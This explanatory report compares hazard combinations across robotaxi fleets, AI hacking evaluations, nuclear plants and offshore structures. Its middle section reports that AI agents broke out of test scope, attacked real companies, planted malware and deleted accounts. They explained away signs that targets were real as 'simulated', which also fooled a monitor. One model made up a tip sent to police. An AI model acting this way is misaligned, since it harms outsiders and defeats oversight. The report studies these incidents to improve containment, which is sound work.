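The first rule addresses the 53 minutes on hold. The second sets a deadline only for the company to send its instruction, so a car in gridlock could receive the instruction within seconds and still be unable to leave. Neither deadline limits how long a car may wait at a junction for an answer from its own company.

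Companies must also report "immobilisations" to the DMV and state whether several of their cars were immobilised at once, which would help regulators spot a common cause. However, the definition covers only cars that stop in a traffic lane and then have to be retrieved or driven by someone. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops would not count, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### The Fourth of July, 2026

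Three days after the 30-second rule took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo prepared this time. It sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreed to restrict where people could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck ones.

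Reports of stalled cars began more than two hours before the show. Several cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to remove them. Some drivers were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours. More than 30 of the cars were trapped in the event's only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one, apparently not detecting that they should drive round it.

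The blackout fix could not help with the July 4 gridlock, because a crowd caused it. The crowd slowed the cars until some batteries ran flat, and it blocked the tow trucks Waymo needed to clear them. It may also have affected communications, as many people in the area reported losing mobile service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). It is unclear whether this stranded any cars.

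This time Waymo coordinated with the city in advance, whereas in December the mayor had been texting its co-chief executive about individual cars. But it had not prepared well enough for one event to disable many cars and delay their rescue at the same time. The company replied that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches. That suggests crowds alone do not always stop the fleet, but the fireworks also led to the closure of a major bridge and sent a huge crowd home at once.

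This combination was foreseeable, since the city had announced the date, the place and the closure. Matthew Raifman, an autonomous vehicle researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told The New York Times (in the article The Star reprinted) that some "edge cases" for robotaxis are ordinary events for a city's transport system. Lurie asked the state to set standards for major events and emergencies, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough".

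### More human help, or less?

Koopman told a reporter, for an article carried by the Cyprus Mail, that regulators should require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size.

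William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the cars would have caused less trouble if they had relied less on people. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that regulators had set the city up for failure by requiring one.

Riggs is right that a human check can make a fleet more fragile, and Waymo's fix follows the same logic. His criticism of the regulators is less convincing. California's 2018 rules required a communication link so that remote staff could follow the car's status and talk to passengers, but that requirement did not oblige a car to wait in a junction until help arrived. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks itself, as a precaution.

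Waymo already has four remote centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and can move work between them if one fails. On 20 December the centres were apparently working but could not keep up, so the backup Cummings proposes would have helped only by adding agents. If an earthquake brought down the mobile network, even extra agents could not reach the cars. Koopman's demand is broader, because a company would have to show what its cars do when the lights, the network and the roads all fail together. Regulators would still have to decide how severe an earthquake the company must plan for.

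California has not required such proof before allowing expansion. In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). In November, the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, but for repeatedly entering construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

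### What an average safety record leaves out

Waymo often answers critics by citing its crash record, which is very good. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. The article's review of 78 serious crashes seemed consistent with that estimate. Most were clearly the fault of other drivers, and when Waymo's cars contributed, it was usually by stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

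This is strong evidence about everyday driving, but it hardly bears on the power cut. Crash statistics would not include a patient harmed because an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Even many crashes that evening would barely have changed the average. If each of the 829 cars had driven for six hours at 10 mph, together they would have covered about 50,000 miles. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by February 2026, or roughly 200 million a year, so those miles would be about 0.025% of a year's driving. If the cars had injured people at 100 times their usual rate throughout, the annual injury rate would have risen by only about 2.5%, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%.

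An average also doesn't show when failures happen. Spread evenly over a year, 1,593 long stops would come to four or five a day. A few agents could handle them, and most residents would never notice. The rate per mile would be the same as if all the stops happened in one evening, when the agents were overloaded and the fire engines were busy. Human drivers cause jams in a blackout too, and Waymo is probably right that the dark signals were the main cause of the gridlock. But unlike human drivers, the robotaxis all depended on the same 70 agents.

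The fleet may well prevent enough injuries every day to be worth an occasional bad evening. That is a good reason not to ban the cars, but it doesn't justify tolerating a weakness that the company can fix. Waymo changed how its cars handle blackouts within weeks, and it did so without withdrawing the service. To judge whether the fleet is ready for an earthquake, a regulator would need to know how many cars could require the same kind of help in the same hour, and how many of them Waymo could help if the power and the phones were out.

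## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests, 2026

Software that runs only in a data centre can also have a hazardous operating domain. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks on its own by running commands, opening web pages and logging in to accounts. The harm it can do depends on which systems those actions can reach. Network settings, permissions and instructions define its domain, and a wrong setting can go unnoticed for as long as the mislabelled lane edge on Cruise's map was.

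An AI agent can cause problems in real systems even when its task looks harmless. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a small model to perform example tasks on random web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. The model made up a sighting and sent it to the police, where it ended up as spam.

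Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four more serious incidents, all during tests of hacking ability.

### Four incidents in seven test runs

Before releasing its models, Anthropic measures how well they can hack. A common test is "capture the flag", in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, built the exercises in which all four incidents happened. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

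| Model | What it did outside the test | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Entered a third party's system, changed settings and read one person's data | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put harmful software in a public repository, from which 15 outside machines installed it, and entered a security company's database | It ran out of time while preparing more |
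| Internal research model | Broke into a system that had nothing to do with the exercise | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the last three incidents in the table after a review of 141,006 runs. The first search missed a batch of transcripts containing the January case, which Anthropic added in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

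### What each condition disabled

Four conditions coincided, and each removed a safeguard that depended on its absence.

| Condition | Safeguard that relied on its absence |
|---|---|
| The task was hacking | Filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products. They would have stopped the exercise itself, so testers switch them off |
| The instructions called the surroundings simulated | The model's reluctance to harm real people, which works only if it recognises them as real |
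| The test had a live internet connection | Isolation, which was meant to make any other lapse harmless |
| The model discounted signs that its targets were real | The model's ability to stop by itself once isolation had failed |

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single safeguard, isolation. The instructions set no limits on where the model could search, and for most tests the company reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

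The fourth condition could also defeat a monitor. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's bias was therefore a common cause that weakened both the model's own restraint and a system meant to catch the model when that restraint failed.

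A fifth condition, in at least three of the incidents, was that the agent had reached a dead end. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit eight times, but a separate misconfiguration had disabled the quit command. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against its intended target without success.

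A model that reaches a dead end starts to explore, which is dangerous when it also has an open connection. This fits the observation in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* that trouble usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Giving the model a clear way to give up without penalty may be an easy safeguard. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with this option, the model quit every time within four steps of finding its target gone.

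### How "this is a simulation" became part of the hazard

In a sealed test, telling the model that its surroundings are simulated is true and lets it get on with the exercise. Once the connection was open, the model could use the same statement to explain away every sign that something had gone wrong.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated. When security companies' scanners installed the software, it took them for scripted actors. The research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

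A rough calculation shows how much of this the false statement can excuse. Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that its surroundings are real, and then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, or about 2%. After three independent signs of that strength they are

20 × 20 × 20 : 999 = 8,000 : 999

or about 89%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. When Anthropic showed the results of those actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly did so for 1%. The false statement can explain a wrong first guess, but hardly one that survived so much evidence.

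A model that expects a perfect replica can't tell from any sign whether its target is real, because the replica would produce all the same signs. The guess can be defended on those grounds, but they also mean that the model can't find out whether it is about to hurt someone, so its decision should not depend on being right about that. Under the rule from the Cruise crash, the model should act only if the chance of harm is below B/D, where D is now the harm of attacking a stranger and B is the harm of failing an exercise. If attacking a stranger is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, the chance must be below 0.1%. Asked at one point how likely it was that its target was real, Mythos 5 answered 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, but even 1% is ten times the limit.

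Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real and had real users, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it and the name matched. The instructions made that inference easier because they described a network with no internet access, where anything reachable must have been put there by the organisers. When Anthropic replayed the run, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model still acted against it about two-thirds of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

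Removing the false statement alone would not have been enough. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI (2026). EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that in the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The institute had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not what they could use the internet for.

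### A rare event or an unnoticed set-up

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The combination looks rare by both figures, but at least one other company was also affected.

In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI reported a similar case at Irregular that month. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

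Irregular says that all these disclosures stem from one issue in a single scenario, where the name chosen for a fictional company matched a real domain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's incidents came from different scenarios, and only one of them resulted from a company's name. The open connection must have affected other scenarios too.

One supplier's error lies behind all of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how often test environments in general let agents reach real systems. Models from several developers, trained separately, made much the same mistake when given an open connection and a misleading name, which makes the cases more useful as evidence of how models behave.

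The open connection was a latent failure. It existed by January, but nobody noticed it until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three incidents within about a day. The evidence had been in the transcripts all along, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything either. Irregular explains that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, which makes a real attack hard to pick out.

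Harmful behaviour was common once the conditions were in place. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary tests, because here another AI system was trying to provoke the behaviour. But they suggest that break-ins were rare in ordinary tests mostly because a model seldom got stuck and then found a way out of the test environment. More runs, or longer ones, would have produced more break-ins.

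METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's scan of its recent internal tests found misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

### A faulty test or a faulty model

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models had been given false information and arguably acted reasonably on it. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google went further, saying its model "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking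 Things* that the important failure was that Claude attacked targets it should have recognised as real, although he also blamed the infrastructure and monitoring.

By September, Anthropic had come to agree with most of his position. It still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it now called the models' behaviour misaligned because they read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

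The replays best support this change of mind. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the harmful software. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated one. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

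When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had decided to stop, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, the company had cited the original decision as grounds for cautious optimism.

Anthropic was judging its own models, but the revision is more credible because it went against the company's interests. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The two explanations are compatible. The test environment let the models reach real companies, and the models' judgement failed to protect those companies, so each problem needs its own design requirement.

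If the environment was at fault, testers cannot assume that their tests are isolated. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, to check that each task can be solved, and to monitor runs live so that they can stop any that go beyond the permitted targets. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open, rather than as statements such as "You do not have internet access", which would then be false. Irregular argues, however, that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it.

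If the model's judgement was at fault, the agent must attack only permitted targets, whether or not its surroundings seem real. No single false statement about the environment should lead it to harm outsiders. Designers can test this by deliberately making such statements false. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

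Training may have made the mistake more likely. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so the company suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one when unsure. It had also omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible from Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

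The second requirement is harder to verify than the first. Engineers can check whether a cable is connected or a network route is open, but they have to test the model's judgement in a simulation, and the model may correctly conclude that it is in one. In Anthropic's exercise, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear whether they would do the same to a real company, or how often.

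Politicians have focused on the test environment. An August 2026 letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. The letter is a legislator's demand, not a regulator's finding. It describes the models as having succeeded in gaining internet access, which fits OpenAI's breakout better than the cases at Irregular, where the models already had access. Containment rules would do little for a test that needs the internet. The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger. Google made its incidents public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, nearly two months after Irregular had alerted it. An error at a shared supplier is hard to recognise if each customer knows only about its own incidents.

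## Earthquake, flood and power loss: how nuclear plants screen combinations of hazards

Nuclear plants have several layers of backup, so that no single failure should lead to disaster. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and the tsunami it caused disabled most of those layers at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, in little more than an hour. Three reactors melted down. About 180 experts contributed to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on the disaster.

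### What the plant was built to survive

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the systems that remove the heat need electricity. The earthquake struck at 14:46 and cut off all power from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started, as designed. About 40 minutes later, sea walls held back the first tsunami wave. Ten minutes later, a much larger wave flooded the site, and only one of the 13 diesel generators kept supplying power.

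| Hazard | What the design assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | At most about magnitude 8 offshore | Magnitude 9.0, with stronger shaking than the design allowed for but no sign of notable damage to safety equipment |
| Flood | 3.1 metres above sea level, revised to 6.1 metres in 2009 | 14 to 15 metres |
| Loss of the grid | Diesel generators take over | They did, until the flood |
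| Loss of the grid and the diesels | Batteries last eight hours | The flood disabled the batteries of three reactors within about 15 minutes, and two reactors had no outside power for two weeks |

The IAEA points out that the design did not account for extreme natural hazards striking together and affecting several reactors. This is only part of the explanation, because the 15-metre wave flooded switchgear and batteries as well as generators, and might well have caused a serious accident even with the grid intact. But the earthquake had already cut the normal power supply, and damage across the region delayed help.

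The figure of 3.1 metres was the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. There were no records of tsunamis from closer sources, which the designers took as support for the low figure. Between 2007 and 2009, the plant's operator, TEPCO, tried a newer model that did not rely only on local records, and it gave a wave of about 15 metres. TEPCO and the regulator wanted further studies and took no precautions against such a wave in the meantime.

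A summary published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists several reasons why the plant's staff could not save the reactors. The first is that TEPCO and the Japanese regulator had failed to protect critical equipment from flooding despite mounting evidence. A better method for finding combinations of hazards would have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

### Listing hazards and marking the links

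In *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Taekema and Brinkman (2019) trace the idea of analyzing combinations of hazards to a 1995 IAEA guide, but they found little guidance on how to choose which combinations to study. The method developed since the 2011 accident starts with a list of everything outside the plant that could harm it.

*Hazards and hazard combinations relevant for the safety of nuclear power plants* (Decker, Brinkman and Raimond, 2017) lists 73 natural hazards and 24 caused by people, such as pipeline accidents. The list was drawn up for ASAMPSA_E, a European research project with 31 partners. The paper gives 5,151 theoretically possible combinations. Experts identified 577 linked pairs, which are more likely to occur together than by chance, and 82 pairs that cannot occur together.

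Analysts record the links between hazards in a matrix that has every hazard as both a row and a column, as guidance from the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA, 2020) recommends. Each cell shows how two hazards are related, which determines how to estimate their joint frequency.

| Link | Example | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| One causes the other | An earthquake causes a tsunami | How often the first occurs, and how likely the second is to follow |
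| Both have the same cause | A cold front brings high wind, lightning and hail | How often the two have occurred together |
| Independent | An earthquake happens during a heatwave | How often each occurs, and how long its effects last |
| Mutually exclusive | Extreme heat and ice on the water | Nothing more, because the pair can be dropped |

Strong wind can lead to flooding inside a reactor building, but the flooding cannot cause wind. Because the links between hazards have a direction, Taekema and Brinkman check each pair in both orders. They also check whether the same hazard could occur twice.

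### Dropping the rare and the mild

No plant can study thousands of combinations in detail, so analysts screen out most of them. The IAEA's *Consideration of External Hazards in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2018) gives five grounds for dropping a single hazard, any one of which is enough:

- The plant's design already covers something at least as damaging.
- Another hazard is much more frequent and at least as harmful.
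- The hazard cannot occur close enough to the plant to affect it.
- The definition of another hazard already includes it.
- It develops so slowly that staff have time to respond.

Under a US standard that the IAEA cites, analysts can then drop any remaining hazard if they cautiously estimate that it would damage a reactor core less than once in a million years.

A hazard that is harmless alone may matter in combination with others. Taekema and Brinkman imagine a building that can withstand the impact of a falling container, but not during extreme wind. They therefore put back every hazard that analysts had dropped because the design covered it. For the research reactor they studied in Petten, the Netherlands, this returned extreme rain and extreme snow to the list. Hazards dropped because they hardly ever occur can stay off the list, since a combination cannot occur more often than its rarest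 hazard.

WENRA also tells analysts to keep spring tides and ordinary rain in the analysis, because they are so common that they may well coincide with something worse. The fifth ground needs similar care, because a second hazard can take up the time or staff that the response relied on.

### Estimating a joint frequency

Two hazards do not have to strike at the same moment. They combine if the second arrives before the plant has recovered from the first. For independent hazards, Taekema and Brinkman therefore include the recovery time, T, as a share of the 8,760 hours in a year:

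frequency of A followed by B = F(A) × F(B) × T/8,760

If each hazard occurs once in 100 years and the plant needs a week (168 hours) to recover from A, the result is

0.01 × 0.01 × 168/8,760 ≈ 0.0000019 a year

or about once in 520,000 years. Doubling the recovery time doubles the frequency. For dependent hazards, the formula is simply the frequency of A multiplied by the probability that B follows.

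Helander (2017), in *Identification and Analysis of External Event Combinations for Hanhikivi 1 PRA*, worked through a dependent case for a plant then being designed on the Finnish coast. Strong wind can bring down the grid. It can also tear up algae and drive them into the intake for the seawater that cools the plant. Gusts above 30 metres per second occur about three times a century at the site, or 0.03 times a year. Helander multiplied this by three fractions:

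- 0.5, because about half of the strongest winds come when the sea is free of ice
- 0.6, the chance that the wind blows towards the plant
- 0.5, the chance that large amounts of algae then collect near the intake

0.03 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0045 a year

That is about once in 220 years. For gusts above 39 metres per second, which exceed the design limit of the grid, the same fractions give 0.00003 a year, or about once in 33,000 years. Helander drops combinations that occur less than once in 100 million years, or less than once in a billion years if they would almost certainly damage the core. Both combinations here occur far more often than these limits.

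The link between wind and algae accounts for almost all of the 0.0045. Heavy algae occur about once in 95 years at the site. If they were independent of the wind and the plant needed a week to recover, the formula above would give about 0.000006 a year for wind followed by algae. Helander's figure is several hundred times as high, even if algae followed by wind is also counted.

The last fraction is the least well supported, because it is a deliberately cautious assumption rather than a measurement. Together, Helander's figures imply that more than four in ten heavy algae events come with gusts above 30 metres per second. Power plants along the same coast could check this estimate against their own records.

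### Finding what fails together

The joint frequency of two hazards does not show what a plant would lose if both occurred. Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues examined those losses for the Paks plant in Hungary in *Assessing the Impact of Combined External Events* (2022). They started with 666 pairs of events and, after screening, calculated the risk of core damage for two combinations.

The first combination was extreme wind and snow. Wind cuts the grid connection, and snow blocks the air intakes of the backup diesel generators. As at Fukushima, the plant loses its normal power supply and its backup to different effects of the same event. The second combination was a moderate earthquake in hot weather. The earthquake disables room cooling, and safety equipment then overheats. This can happen even if the plant could withstand either the earthquake or the heat alone.

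The diesels' cooling water runs into the same drains as rainwater, so a storm that cuts grid power also fills the drains when the diesels have to run. The plant had recently added two pipelines, and Siklossy and colleagues judged the remaining risk negligible.

They estimated that the two combinations would damage a core about once in 5 million years, compared with once in 50,000 years for single external hazards other than earthquakes. So combinations seem to add only about 1% to that risk. The true share is probably higher, because the plant's studies of single hazards already included some combinations, such as those that cause floods or block the river intake.

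These results can't be compared with the 220 years for Hanhikivi, which is how often the wind and algae would coincide, not how often they would damage a core. Helander expected the plant to cope with most such events. The two studies are better compared on how they treat independent hazards. Helander set earthquakes aside because they are not linked to any other hazard on the list. Siklossy and colleagues kept independent pairs if one of the hazards was frequent or long-lasting, and found that an earthquake in hot weather was about eight times as risky as wind and snow. The Hungarian rule is safer, although Helander may have missed little by excluding earthquakes, because Finland has less extreme heat than Hungary.

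The Paks study also led to proposals for inexpensive improvements. For example, the diesels could draw air from inside the building during a snowstorm, and emergency generators could power the room cooling. These proposals seem more valuable than the totals because they would make sense even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Design basis, design extension and cliff edges

The results help set the plant's design basis, which is the set of events and severities it must withstand. WENRA requires a return period of at least 10,000 years, meaning that a more severe event should occur at most once in that time on average. Credible combinations count as separate events. But WENRA considers it unreasonable to combine a 10,000-year storm intensity with a 10,000-year storm duration unless the two are clearly correlated, because the combination would be far rarer than either alone.

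For any one kind of hazard, a plant has about a 0.6% chance over 60 years of experiencing an event worse than the 10,000-year one, and it faces many kinds of hazard. Regulators therefore also require analysis of design extension conditions, which are more severe than the design basis. In this analysis, engineers may use realistic estimates instead of cautious ones, and they look for reasonably practicable improvements. WENRA wants them to consider, for example, a site that is completely cut off, with no outside power or supplies.

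This analysis includes a search for cliff edges, where a slightly worse event has a far worse outcome. For example, water just below the top of a sea wall does no harm, but slightly higher water can flood every generator behind it. If a plant failed just beyond its design basis, it would suffer core damage about once in 10,000 years from that hazard alone.

WENRA defines the margin as the distance between the design-basis event and the event at which the plant can no longer guarantee its basic safety functions, such as cooling the fuel. Engineers can express it in physical units, such as metres of water, or as a difference in frequency. To estimate it, they examine each set of equipment that could perform these functions. The weakest part limits each set, and the strongest set determines the plant's margin.

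At Fukushima Daiichi, the air-cooled generators for reactors 2 and 4 apparently survived the flood, but the flood disabled their switchgear, which was in a basement. A generator for reactor 6, in a separate building on higher ground, kept running, and staff later connected reactor 5 to it. Both reactors survived, partly because they had been shut down for some time and were producing less heat. The plant had such connections only between pairs of reactors, so the working generator could not supply the other four.

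### Where the method is weak

Data on joint events are scarce, so experts estimate the missing probabilities. A 50-year record has only about a 0.5% chance of containing a given 10,000-year event, and even less chance of showing what usually accompanies it. Nobody at Paks had seen snow block the diesels' air intakes, so Siklossy and colleagues assumed a probability of 0.1 that heavy snowfall would block them. For the earthquake in hot weather, experts estimated the probability of core damage at each outdoor temperature once the room cooling had failed. Shifting these estimates by 1°C doubled or halved the risk.

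Most of the screening effort goes into pairs of hazards. With 40 hazards there are 780 pairs, but 9,880 groups of three and 91,390 groups of four. Helander also looks for a third hazard linked to both members of any pair that remains after screening. This keeps the work manageable, but could miss a chain in which the third hazard is directly linked to only one of the pair.

A combination of three hazards can be more common than a combination of two. Helander estimates that at Hanhikivi, strong wind, snow and algae coincide about once in 3,600 years, but strong wind and extreme cold only about once in 590,000 years.

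The thresholds also rest on judgement. The Hungarian study of Paks drops events rarer than once in 10 million years, while Helander's Finnish study normally sets the limit at once in 100 million. Helander expects strong wind with extreme rain about once in 56 million years, so the Finnish study keeps a combination that the Paks limit would exclude. Nobody can measure such frequencies directly, and WENRA warns analysts not to dismiss a hazard solely because its estimated frequency falls below a general limit.

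The IAEA wrote in 2018 that the industry had no formal procedure even for identifying linked hazards and left this to analysts and their reviewers. Users of the ASAMPSA_E guidance still wanted better ways to treat uncertainty in hazard combinations and rare events, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Seventy experts met in France in September 2023 to compare methods, and the NEA's *Sharing experience in safety assessment of nuclear facilities* describes the lessons as an aid to further development.

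### What an AI developer could copy

The matrix needs little adaptation. A few rows for a robotaxi fleet, based on what happened in San Francisco, might look like this:

| First condition | Dark signals | Mobile network down | Remote staff overloaded | Roads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Causes | May cause | May cause | May cause |
| Large crowd | No link | May cause | May cause | Causes |
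| Remote staff overloaded | No link | No link | – | May cause |

Anyone filling in the first row would have to ask what happens when one power cut causes all four conditions. The matrix requires no probabilities, so a developer could draw it up before collecting any data.

The recovery-time formula is useful for latent failures, where T is the time until someone notices and repairs the fault. The internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests was open from January or earlier until July, so T/8,760 was about 0.5, and a second condition that arose several times a year was likely to coincide with it. Frequent checks of the connection would have reduced T, and therefore the frequency of every combination that included the fault.

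Developers can also search for cliff edges in anything with a measurable capacity. For example, Waymo could use a simulation to find the load at which its remote staff start to fall behind, then state its margin in requests per minute.

Two of WENRA's design rules would also apply to AI systems. The first is to prefer protection that works without controls or human action. For a hacking test, that means a physically disconnected network rather than an instruction to stay offline. The second is to check that protection against one hazard does not weaken protection against another. For example, a dyke built against river floods can trap rainwater on the site. Waymo's blackout fix, which removes a human confirmation, needs such a check.

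The 10,000-year return period is harder to transfer. A robotaxi company can use weather and power-cut records much as a nuclear plant does, but there is no comparable record of how often users will give an AI agent a particular mix of instructions, and each new model may change which mixes are dangerous. A fleet also has more exposure than a single plant. If each of 4,000 cars independently met a hazardous event once every 10,000 years on average, the fleet would meet one every two and a half years. Nuclear analysts can also add up the risks from very different hazards because they all lead to one outcome, core damage. AI has no agreed equivalent.

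Developers also lack a list of the parts of a neural network that keep an agent from attacking a stranger, comparable to engineers' list of the pumps and valves that keep a reactor core cool. They can model the loss of a network link or a remote operator, but they can't model the loss of the AI's judgement in the same way.

Finally, floods can be ranked by water level. If water at 6 metres disables a generator, water at 7 metres will too, so engineers can raise the level until something fails. A learned model may handle a severe case but fail on a milder one, so a developer who tests only the most severe version of a combination could miss the failure. In one of Anthropic's replays, a model often stopped when it saw a notice forbidding access but continued when it saw further evidence that its target was real.

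## Wind, waves and current: how offshore structures are designed for joint extremes

Engineers can rank floods by water level, but they have no single scale for the severity of storms at sea. An oil platform or offshore wind turbine has to withstand wind, waves and current together, and the most dangerous combination may not include a record value for any of them.

The strongest wind, the highest waves and the fastest current expected in a century rarely arrive together, but a simple, cautious design assumes that they do. Ross, Astrup and colleagues (2018) report in *On environmental contours for marine and coastal design* that allowing for how rarely they coincide typically lowers the calculated forces by 5% to 40%, so a designer who ignores this pays for steel that the structure does not need.

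Checking each condition separately saves steel but can miss a dangerous combination. Every structure has a natural period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once after a push. Moderate waves that arrive at that period may load the structure more than much higher waves that do not. Similarly, Haselsteiner, Coe and colleagues (2021) point out in *A benchmarking exercise for environmental contours* that loads on wind turbines often peak at intermediate wind speeds, because the controller turns the blades out of stronger winds.

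### What "once in a century" means for a mixture

A wave height with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year. A platform that stands for 30 years has about a 26% chance of meeting at least one higher wave (1 − 0.99³⁰).

With two or more conditions, the return period no longer determines a single set of design values. An engineer can raise the wave height a little, lower the current a little, and keep the same probability that both are exceeded. That probability also depends heavily on how the conditions are linked. Ross and colleagues calculate that the 100-year wind, wave and current would occur together in 1 year out of 100 if they always coincided, but in 1 year out of a million if they were independent.

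Some codes use a rule of thumb when nobody has measured how waves and current are related. For pipelines on the seabed, the classification society DNV suggests combining the 100-year wave with the 10-year current, or the 10-year wave with the 100-year current. If waves and current are independent, this is cautious, because the two would fall in the same year only once in 1,000 years. But it is not cautious enough if the highest waves always bring the fastest current.

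### Drawing the contour

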